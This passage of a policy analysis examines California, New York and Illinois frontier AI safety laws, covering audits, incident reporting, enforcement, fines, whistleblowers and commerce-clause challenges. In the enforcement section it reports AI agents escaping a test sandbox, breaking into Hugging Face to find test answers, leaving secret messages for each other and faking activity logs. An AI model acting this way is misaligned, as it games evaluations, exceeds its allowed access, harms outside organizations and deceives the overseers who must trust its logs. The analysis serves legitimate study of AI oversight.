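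The California and Illinois laws could complement each other. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few such standards exist for frontier AI, and California's working groups could help identify some. However, the Illinois audit duty starts on the day California's verification system is due and a year before California's register is due, so the first Illinois auditors may get little help from either.

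### Learning or bargaining

States copied the audit requirement before any state had tried it. Legislators learned from debates in other states which objections to expect, and they answered them with later start dates, narrower audits and a register of auditors. This helped them pass bills, but it gave them no evidence that an audit makes a catastrophe less likely.

The biggest change between 2025 and 2026 was in the attitudes of two leading developers. MLex (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, SB 813 and AB 1405. In 2024 Anthropic had said that some form of outside testing would probably become a legal requirement, but that it was not yet obvious what would work. It wanted to "prototype such a regime and generate evidence about it". By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing of the most powerful models and the power to block unsafe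 releases, as with aircraft. He argued that risks that had once been abstract were now "clearly here".

Amodei based his argument on what the models could do, not on results from any state. CSIS likewise links the growth of concern in Washington to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April 2026.

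So bargaining explains the audit's history better than learning does, though on one point a company subject to the law asked for more than the state required. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would have had an outside evaluator publish a review of the developer's risk report and state any disagreement with its conclusions. Illinois's auditor does not have to do that.

California's final law also gives the state a weaker way to update its rules than earlier proposals would have. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise the computing thresholds every year by regulation. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The California Governor's Office (2025) says the department will base its recommendations on input from interested groups, technological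 developments and international standards. It does not mention evidence about how well the law is working, although interested groups could supply some.

Legislators could start to learn from results in 2028, when Illinois's audits begin, and by 2029 they should be able to see whether auditors find breaches that companies had not disclosed. But California's incoming governor has promised quick action on recommendations that include independent testing. If the legislature passes them in 2027, California will again be acting before any state has results.

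### What developers published before SB 53

The evidence for a California effect depends on what companies were already doing. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI companies voluntarily committed to assess and reduce severe risks and to publish a safety framework. By July 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer, leading developers were publishing such frameworks, along with model cards that described the safety tests on new models. But companies differed in what they disclosed and when, and sometimes did not publish a model card.

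The quality of the work also varied. A 2025 index cited by CSIS and produced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Another project graded companies on how well they had kept the Seoul commitments, giving Anthropic a B-minus and the other leading developers a C or worse.

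SB 53 therefore could do little to make leading companies start publishing frameworks, but much more to improve the frameworks. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and its allies did not promise such improvements. They told legislators that the requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They had a reason to understate the bill's effect, since they were trying to reassure people who worried about the cost, but the law's requirements match their description on most points.

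| Practice | In mid-2025 | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Leading developers published one, with varying content | Every large frontier developer must publish one and follow it |
| Safety report on each new model | Common, but sometimes missing | Due by the time of release |
| Risks from internal use of models | No major developer published an assessment | Confidential summaries to the state |
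| Outside testing of models | Some developers used it | The developer must disclose how far it did |

SB 53's biggest new requirements concerned internal use of models. The July 2025 version would have made developers publish their assessments of the risks from models they use only inside the company. It would also have made them disclose how much access outside testers had before a model's release, and any limits on what those testers could say. The final law instead requires confidential summaries of the internal-use assessments, and developers must disclose only how far outsiders took part in risk assessments. Both changes brought the law closer to what companies were already doing.

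### What may have changed since January 2026

The best test would be to compare each developer's mid-2025 framework with its current one, clause by clause. The clearest sign of a California effect would be if a company that had resisted publishing a framework released its first one just as the law took effect. SB 53 makes later changes easier to study because a developer must now publish a justification whenever it materially changes its framework.

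Less direct evidence suggests that SB 53 has not made the frameworks much more precise. In July 2026, six months after the law took effect, the NYU Stern Center complained that several developers still made commitments too vague to audit. Its example was a promise that a company "may also solicit external expert input". Bullock's criticism of xAI's cursory framework also suggests this. But we can't tell from either criticism whether the documents would have been even vaguer without the law.

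SB 53 may even encourage companies to make vaguer safety commitments. Suppose a company's framework promises to stop training a model that passes a certain danger threshold. Breaking that promise could already damage the company's reputation before 2026, and now it can also lead to a fine of up to $1 million. A framework that says the company "may consider" stopping carries much less legal risk. The company can lawfully switch to the vaguer wording if it publishes the new version and explains why.

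If developers have weakened their promises to pause since January 2026, the law could be part of the cause, because a weaker promise reduces the risk of a fine. Competition could also explain it, because a company that stops training while its rivals continue may fall behind. The published justifications may help distinguish these causes, although a company is unlikely to write that it was trying to avoid a fine. Whether developers have followed the promises they left in place is a separate question about enforcement.

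Any effect SB 53 has on developers' frameworks will probably extend beyond California. The law requires a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models, whether or not Californians use them, so a developer cannot comply by writing safety rules only for its California customers. Carmakers could choose whether to build cars to California's standards for the rest of the country, but SB 53's national reach comes partly from how the law defines the developer's duty.

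### Europe, shared authors and stronger models

Even if the frameworks have improved, California's law may not be the reason. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against attack. Its code of practice explains in detail how to comply. A developer that follows the code to sell in Europe will already have done most of what SB 53 requires.

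The code also requires developers to have third parties evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find suitable experts. SB 53 requires only disclosure about outside evaluation. So if a developer begins to use more outside evaluators, the code is a more likely cause than SB 53.

The wording of the companies' frameworks could help separate the influence of the European code from that of the state laws. A new section on large-scale manipulation would suggest European influence, because the state laws do not cover that risk. A definition of catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would suggest the influence of the state laws. A general section on biological weapons would reveal little, because the European code, the state laws and the companies' earlier frameworks all cover them.

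CSIS argues that the European rules, California's rules and the companies' practices developed together between late 2023 and 2025 because many of the same people worked on them. It doubts that either Europe or California led. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, publicly supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group that worked on reducing technical risks for the European code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, helped write both the code's section on transparency and the expert report behind SB 53. The same few companies commented on the drafts, and some of the same advocacy groups took part in both Europe and the United States. Anthropic published its own model rules in 2025 to influence legislators.

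CSIS also cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that compared companies' published frameworks with the European code and found a great deal of agreement. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, so a legal duty under it cannot explain the agreement. The simpler explanation is that legislators borrowed from what companies already did, although companies might have written their frameworks with future laws in mind.

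The CSIS account explains well why the documents look alike, but it does not settle whether the law matters, because a company that would have written a framework anyway might not have kept it. CSIS describes how governments turned away from safety after 2023 and how international summits came to focus on investment and adoption. Some companies might then have let their voluntary commitments lapse. SB 53's main effect could be to keep companies from dropping their frameworks, and someone looking only for improvements in the frameworks would miss that effect.

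Developers have also changed their practice for reasons unrelated to any of these laws. After Anthropic restricted Mythos, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. No state law requires this testing, yet it covers models used in every state. The increase in outside testing from 2025 to 2026 could therefore be wrongly credited to California's law.

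### What state law can take credit for

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer can no longer legally abandon its framework, or weaken it without telling the public, even if it never signed a voluntary commitment. This holds nationwide because the framework covers the company's models wherever people use them. The law has this effect whether or not the company has improved its safety work.

The confidential summaries on internal use are the part of the law most likely to produce new information. No major developer was publishing such assessments in mid-2025, and neither the Seoul commitments nor the European code has developers send them to an American state. A developer that had never assessed these risks carefully may do so now that it has to report on them. Because the summaries are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether this has happened or whether companies are just giving the state the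 assessments they were already making.

California's influence on other legislatures is easier to see than its influence on companies. The "de facto national standard" that New York's sponsors hoped for has come about partly because other states copied California's law. These copied laws matter less for companies that already follow California's rules everywhere, but they let two more attorneys general enforce similar rules.

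The Illinois audit requirement will be a stronger test of whether one state can change what developers do, because it goes beyond what most of them were doing before. An auditor who examines a developer's framework for Illinois will examine the same document and much of the same safety work that protect people in the other 49 states, so fixing a problem the auditor finds will benefit those people too. Illinois's share of the credit will depend on how many developers have already hired auditors for other reasons by 2028.

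## Whether states can enforce these laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but the state can act only on violations that someone notices. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in 2025 that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance", so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The first year has mostly matched that prediction. A watchdog group made the best-known accusation, and the most serious incident became public because the two companies involved announced it. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, so the evidence on enforcement comes only from California.

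### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity risk level in the company's published safety framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

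OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said the safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it published with the model, and said its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy. But it also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

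The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so the company could not rule out that ability. The group added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the same documents and said they did not look ambiguous to him.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No lawsuit or fine over the complaint has since become public.

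The outcome of a lawsuit would have been hard to predict. SB 53 exempts statements about compliance that were reasonable and made in good faith, which probably protects OpenAI's public denials. The duty to follow a safety framework has no such exemption, so a court would have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favor the Midas Project. But a safety framework isn't a contract, and a judge may hesitate to fine a company for breaking a rule that could be read two ways.

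The attorney general also cannot settle such questions in advance. Senator Scott Wiener told legislators that late amendments to SB 53 had removed the office's authority to issue regulations, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters. The office can therefore tell companies how precise a framework must be only by suing one whose framework is too vague.

The attorney general can enforce only the promises that companies still make, and even a successful lawsuit might just give them another reason to write vague ones. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels.

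### Why the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of their hacking ability escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers.

On 10 August, two California Assembly committees held a joint hearing on AI and cybersecurity, which they had scheduled before the break-in. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told them the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local doesn't quote his reasons, but most of his reasoning can be inferred from the four kinds of critical safety incident in the Act.

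| Kind of incident | What else SB 53 requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them | Death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A cyberattack without human oversight is the right type of event, but the damage was far too small |
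| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and did not occur in a test meant to provoke it | Arguable |

The first three are straightforward, but the fourth is harder because there is evidence that the models did deceive OpenAI. OpenAI gave the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research access to investigate the incident. In late August, they reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs.

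SB 53 excludes only tests meant to provoke a model into deceiving its developer. KQED reports that the exclusion covers the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. If the exclusion doesn't apply, an official would have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The official could decide that it didn't, because the agents were cheating on a test and did little damage, or that it did, because agents that coordinate in secret and falsify their logs are difficult for any developer to control.

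Cal OES may not have considered this when Snow testified, because the evidence of faked logs became public only afterwards. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes the reporting duty as covering death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and does not mention deception. Companies that read the law the same way will report too little.

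In September a Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that by the end of that month, OpenAI had notified 100 outside organizations of misaligned activity by its models. One reasonable argument for the threshold is that a small office that received a separate report on each of these could miss the few that mattered.

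But the hearing also showed how more reports could help companies find problems they had missed. In CalMatters' transcript of the hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's witness said that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,000 of its own test logs. The review found three cases in which Anthropic's models had entered the systems of real organizations because someone had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. Meta later disclosed similar incidents, and Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier one in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these incidents either.

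OpenAI publicly announced its models' role on 21 July, eight days after the intrusion ended. That was sooner than SB 53's 15-day deadline would have required, and a report to Cal OES would have been confidential. The law would be more useful for companies that don't disclose incidents voluntarily. KQED notes that other developers may have had similar incidents without saying so, and under the current threshold Cal OES has no right to find out.

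### The vetoed bill, and OpenAI's amendment

Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he is probably right. The bill would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. That included incidents in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. OpenAI could still have argued that stealing test answers did not make mass casualties or $500 million in damage more likely, but that argument would have been much harder to make than the one it needed under SB 53.

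It is much less certain whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. Calvin thinks the bill would have required companies to take more measures against loss of control, and a former OpenAI employee estimated that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Neither claim shows that OpenAI would have isolated this test properly, since the company already believed it had.

Governor Newsom has moved toward SB 1047, the bill he vetoed. In September he ordered state agencies to develop safety recommendations, and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of the measures came from that bill. Wiener told KQED that he still considers SB 53 strong but doesn't think the work is finished.

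On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that it covers frontier models during training and evaluation and requires developers to monitor them for serious incidents. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, which it had originally opposed.

As Constantin describes it, the company's proposed law would cover only behavior that might get past another organization's security and expose its confidential data. It would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but not an agent that knocked a hospital's website offline without taking data, or one that deceived OpenAI but stayed inside its systems. OpenAI's own standard for notifying outsiders is broader. The notices Duball describes also went to organizations whose online services the models might have made unavailable.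 Legislators could reasonably ask the company to tell the state at least as much as it tells the organizations its models may have affected.

On 27 October the California Assembly held an oversight hearing on the outcomes of SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan committed to a package of bills in the next session, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

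### Which laws the attorney general is using

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by early September, and he subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. So far the investigation looks more like a use of older laws than a test of SB 53.

The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an investigation into incidents resulting from OpenAI's operations and models. It adds that the department is monitoring the industry's compliance with "California laws". According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, Bonta said he was watching whether AI companies complied with state law on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy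 and civil rights. That list does not include SB 53.

Bonta also has a source of authority over OpenAI that he lacks over other AI companies, because OpenAI needed his approval to restructure in 2025 and signed a binding agreement with his office. The agreement includes security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. If OpenAI breaks the agreement, Bonta may have a stronger case than SB 53 would give him.

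SB 53 could still apply. The reporting threshold limits what OpenAI had to tell Cal OES, but it doesn't excuse the company from following its own framework. FPF's *California's SB 53* explains that a framework must also address catastrophic risk from models that a company uses internally. If OpenAI failed to carry out monitoring or containment that its framework promised, the attorney general could sue, whether or not the incident was reportable. He could also sue if OpenAI had misled the public about its compliance.

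The subpoena matters because the outside investigation had large gaps. METR and Redwood Research examined the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked, how far its security had failed or how effectively it had responded. Calvin told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question. An attorney general can demand documents about all of this, and a company cannot limit the inquiry as a condition of access.

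States without a frontier AI law took similar steps, some of them sooner. On 4 August, a coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, criticizing the company for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The coalition thought OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, about five weeks before California served its own.

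This weakens the claim that states need frontier laws in order to investigate frontier developers. But general consumer law mostly protects people from deceptive or unfair business practices, and it doesn't easily apply to a company whose unreleased model broke into another company. Under SB 53, a prosecutor would face a simpler question, whether the developer did what it promised in its framework. No state has yet taken that question to court.

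### What a fine would cost

Bonta's office can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a $1 million fine would equal about eight minutes of revenue, and New York's $3 million maximum for a repeat violation would equal about 23 minutes.

The $1 million fine is a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold would earn that amount in about 17 and a half hours. The penalty therefore weighs more on companies that have just come under the law than on those with the largest models.

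Deterrence depends on how the fine compares with the cost of obeying. Suppose a company as large as Anthropic could comply with its framework only by delaying a model for a week, and the delay cost it 1 percent of that week's revenue, or about $13 million. Releasing the model on time would cost $1 million even if the company were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. If it expected a one-in-four chance of that fine, the expected cost would be $250,000, about a fiftieth of the cost of the delay.

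The state could close some of that gap by counting a breach as many violations. Nolan reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on how severe the breach was and how long it lasted. No court has yet decided whether a single release that breaks a framework is one violation or several. In the example, the expected fine would match the cost of the delay only if the state proved 13 violations and was certain to catch the company, or 52 if it had a one-in-four chance of catching it.

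A state lawsuit could hurt a company in ways beyond the fine. It would let the state obtain internal emails and question engineers under oath, and a court's finding that the company had broken its safety promises could help people who sued it later. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to sell shares to the public, and investors may care far more about a safety lawsuit than about a $1 million fine. But these risks give a company little reason to worry if it doesn't expect the state to sue or at least investigate publicly.

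Stronger remedies are available. Fines could rise with the cost of training the model, as the largest fines under SB 1047 would have. Courts could also block AI programs that pose severe risks, instead of fining their developers afterwards. Leathley reports that Anthropic supported giving courts this power in an October 2026 letter to Newsom. SB 53 itself provides only a fine when a developer violates its own safety framework. California's general unfair competition law lets the attorney general seek a court order against unlawful business practices, but nobody has tried to use it for this purpose.

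An order to delay a release would solve most of the problem in the example above, because the company could no longer gain by releasing early. But a judge would have to decide quickly whether a model was dangerous, probably with the company's experts on one side and very few qualified people available to the other.

### Staff, budgets and reports

California has disclosed little about the resources behind SB 53. The Cal OES page for submitting reports lists no staff numbers, budget or count of reports received. The first public count of incidents, due on 1 January 2027 in the yearly report to the legislature, could easily be zero. At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan called it "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed, and the largest incident since then did not meet them either.

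A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies ignored their duty, or that the definition excluded everything of interest. The quarterly summaries on internal use would be more informative, since large developers have to send them whether or not anything has gone wrong. Even a list of the companies that had filed them would help answer Bauer-Kahan's complaint that nobody could tell whether companies were complying.

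The reporting portal belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that coordinates the state's defenses against cyberattacks. The center's staff are well placed to understand a report about hacking but may need outside help with one about biological weapons. On the day of the August hearing, Newsom announced a new AI cyber defense program at the center. The program should bring in people who understand AI, but their job will be to protect computer systems in California, not to check on developers.

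Bonta's office also planned in late 2025 to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* describes an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program" that Bonta was building. The same staff will have to enforce all of California's AI laws. Bonta spoke to reporters about chatbots that have sexual conversations with children or tell them how to commit suicide. Those cases have identifiable victims, and a prosecutor with a small team may sensibly prioritize them over a dispute about the wording of a safety framework.

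Frontier developers have become a higher priority since the summer. On 30 September, Bonta called OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). His statement followed an incident in which another company was the victim and which drew the whole industry's attention. The Midas Project's complaint, which concerned a possible breach before any harm had occurred, has led to no public action.

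New York and Illinois may find it easier to pay for enforcement, because both can charge large developers for the cost of running their laws. New York's office can also write regulations, so it could tell companies how detailed a framework has to be or ask for reports on near misses. California's enforcers can't write regulations or bill developers for the cost of running the law.

### Employees as a source of evidence

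A state with few staff of its own depends heavily on people inside the companies to report problems. SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only safety staff who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company.

An episode at OpenAI shows how much the second limit could matter. The company fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Duball summarizes. One of them had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood Research in the review of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and violated its policies.

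Whoever is right in that dispute, SB 53 does not protect an employee for telling an outside evaluator about a danger, even if the employee works on safety. Yet evaluators are the people most likely to understand the information, and they produced much of what the state knows about this incident. SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures also omits Cal OES, the agency that receives incident reports. California's general whistleblower law may not protect these disclosures either, because it covers reports of legal violations, and a break-in below the reporting threshold may not be one.

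Legislators could fairly easily add Cal OES and state-recognized evaluators to the list. Companies would object that employees might leak trade secrets, so the evaluators would need a duty of confidentiality. The verification organizations that California plans to recognize by 2028 would be well suited to this role.

### Carnegie's advice on carrying out the law

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published advice by Ziosi and colleagues for officials implementing SB 53. They argue that early choices will shape how California manages AI risks for years, and they single out three: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

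The first year supports their concern about the last two. A more detailed framework would have shown whether OpenAI needed extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. A better system for sorting incident reports would let Cal OES lower its reporting threshold without overwhelming its staff with minor events. For example, developers could send a short notice of every unauthorized entry into an outside system and a full report only when officials asked for one.

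But California's agencies control few of these choices. Cal OES can design its forms and offer guidance, but it cannot widen the statutory definition of a critical safety incident. Much of the advice is therefore for the legislature, and Ziosi and colleagues accept that SB 53 should not be the last law. They say California will need better ways to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that could fully automate AI research.

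Their broader defense of SB 53 is that it produces evidence for later laws. By that standard, the Hugging Face episode was not a complete failure, because it exposed a specific gap that led OpenAI to propose an amendment in August and legislators to promise bills in October. However, the evidence came from voluntary disclosures, and the law's own reporting system contributed nothing the public could see. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has some influence over what happens next because he now works at Cal OES.

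### Few developers to watch, and few federal tools

Defenders of state enforcement can point out that it covers very few companies. If a dozen large developers each send Cal OES a summary every three months, the office will receive 48 a year, or about one a week. A few capable people could read all of them, along with every published framework and system card. Inspecting thousands of restaurants or factories is a much larger job for a state.

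That helps with missing documents and obvious contradictions, but less with checking whether a document is true. The Hugging Face investigation involved about 1,200 agents that had found a shared message board, and specialists with access to OpenAI's records still covered only part of what happened. A state office would need that kind of access and skill for even one serious case. It could hire outside experts, as attorneys general often do in technical cases, but many of the best-qualified people work for the developers or depend on their cooperation.

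States can also share the work. In June 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). A similar coalition could pay for experts that no single office could justify hiring. From January, New York will be able to join California in enforcing nearly identical frontier laws, and Illinois will follow with its framework duty in 2028.

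Events in 2026 give little support to critics who would rather leave enforcement to the federal government. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records about the break-in from OpenAI "to little avail". The safety commitments that companies made to the White House in September are not binding. The Federal Trade Commission has opened its own investigation of OpenAI and other developers, but because it is a consumer protection agency, it faces much the same difficulty as the states in applying laws written for other purposes to the incident.

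A future federal agency could have more money and staff, access to classified intelligence and the power to license auditors. But if Congress had it enforce SB 53's text, it would still have found the Hugging Face incident below the threshold and faced the same argument over what OpenAI's framework meant. The statute defines an incident narrowly, sets a small fine and lets developers make vague promises. California can change these provisions as soon as its legislature returns.

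## Whether the laws would survive in court

A stronger SB 53 would help only if courts upheld it. Opponents of state AI laws have relied mostly on the commerce clause, arguing that one state may not impose its rules on a national industry. They can also argue that requiring companies to publish safety documents compels speech, violating the First Amendment. That argument has received less attention in the debate over frontier models, but federal judges have recently used it to block several of California's reporting laws.

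No known lawsuit had challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. The best guide to how they would fare in court is past cases on other subjects, including pork and pregnancy centers.

### The commerce clause tests

The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade among the states. Courts infer from this that states may not obstruct that trade even where Congress has not acted, a rule called the dormant commerce clause.

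A judge first asks whether a state law favors the state's own businesses over outsiders. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law*, courts generally strike down a law that favors them unless it is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and no reasonable, nondiscriminatory alternative exists. If the law treats everyone alike, the judge may ask whether it controls business that takes place wholly in other states. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), an evenhanded law can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

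*Pike* concerned an Arizona order requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. The order protected growers, and the Supreme Court noted that it was not a safety law and that the Court had long accepted local safety regulation.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened both the territorial test and the balancing test. California had banned the sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in. The state imports nearly all its pork, so out-of-state farmers would pay most of the cost. They conceded that the law treated them the same as California farmers but argued that it effectively controlled how farms in other states operated.

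The Court refused to treat that as an almost automatic reason to strike down a law, since nearly every state law has some effect outside the state. The farmers had relied on older cases about the prices of milk, liquor and beer, which the Court read as cases about protectionism. New York, for example, had barred out-of-state dairy farmers from undercutting its own.

On balancing, the justices split four ways.

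| Justices | Could a court balance the costs and benefits? | Had the farmers described a substantial burden? | Result they favored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Let the case continue |

Six justices were willing to weigh the law's benefits against its burden on interstate commerce, and five thought the farmers had described a substantial burden. The farmers lost because only four justices held both views. Barrett saw a substantial burden but declined to weigh it, because she thought nobody could put the moral and health benefits of better-treated pigs on the same scale as the costs to farmers.

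On those votes, a company challenging an AI law would need one more justice than the farmers won. It would have to persuade Sotomayor or Kagan that the burden was heavier than in *Ross*, or persuade Barrett that a judge can compare compliance costs with a lower risk of catastrophe, and neither looks easy.

### How the frontier laws would fare

None of the three laws is meant to protect local companies. Most of the developers they cover have their headquarters in California, so SB 53 burdens the state's own industry. a16z's *The Evidence Gap*, which restates the investors' case against state AI laws, accepts that states rarely design such laws to treat outsiders worse. One clause in New York's act exempts academic research at colleges in the state, and an out-of-state university could call that discriminatory. But no university is known to train models at the scale the act covers, and a court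 could extend or remove the exemption and leave the rest of the act in force.

Location matters more for the territorial test. California mostly regulates offices within its borders, while New York and Illinois regulate safety work that developers do mostly in California. Perault and Ramaswamy objected that New York's disclosure duties would make a company in Seattle or Austin publish information about practices it chooses and carries out there. They added that the developer of an open-source model cannot keep it out of New York, because people can download it even if the developer forbids its use there. The law might therefore reach a developer that does no business in the state.

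A federal court in New York accepted similar reasoning in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997), when it blocked a state law on indecent material online because website owners had no way to keep New Yorkers out. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that Trump's order against state AI laws is at odds with how the doctrine has developed since.

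But the territorial argument has survived *Ross* in a narrower form. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales made entirely in other states. The American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a legal memo for a start-up lobby, notes that the court did not require proof of discrimination. The memo admits that the position is less clear for laws that regulate out-of-state conduct without setting prices, and the frontier laws fall into that category. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) traces the limit on regulating other states to several parts of the Constitution. If that is right, *Ross* did not remove the limit, because it ruled only on the dormant commerce clause.

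Illinois's law is the most vulnerable to this argument. It lacks the territorial limit in New York's law, and its yearly audit requires the most from out-of-state companies. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois has also struck down a state's rules under the territorial test. In *Legato Vapors v. Cook* (2017), six years before *Ross*, it rejected Indiana's rules on how out-of-state factories made vaping liquid. Illinois could reply that it regulates companies whose models its residents use, and a judge could save the law by reading it to cover only those companies.

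Perault and Ramaswamy distinguish AI laws from California's pork rules under the balancing test in two main ways. They argue that a farmer could raise some pigs to California's standard and others more cheaply, or stop selling there, but a developer can't write a safety framework for one state alone. Farmers could also raise prices, while many people use AI models for free. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* adds that AI involves interstate commerce and speech much more than earlier technologies did.

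These differences are real, but they matter less under the final laws. New York's ban on risky releases could have kept a model off the market everywhere, and the state dropped it. The revenue threshold exempts start-ups, which were Perault and Ramaswamy's main concern, from most of the duties. A developer can use one framework to comply in all three states.

The compliance costs also look modest compared with those in the pork case, which the farmers' side estimated at $290 million to $348 million. If a dozen developers each spent $10 million a year complying with all three laws, the total would be $120 million, less than half the lower estimate. Four justices thought even the farmers had not shown a substantial burden.

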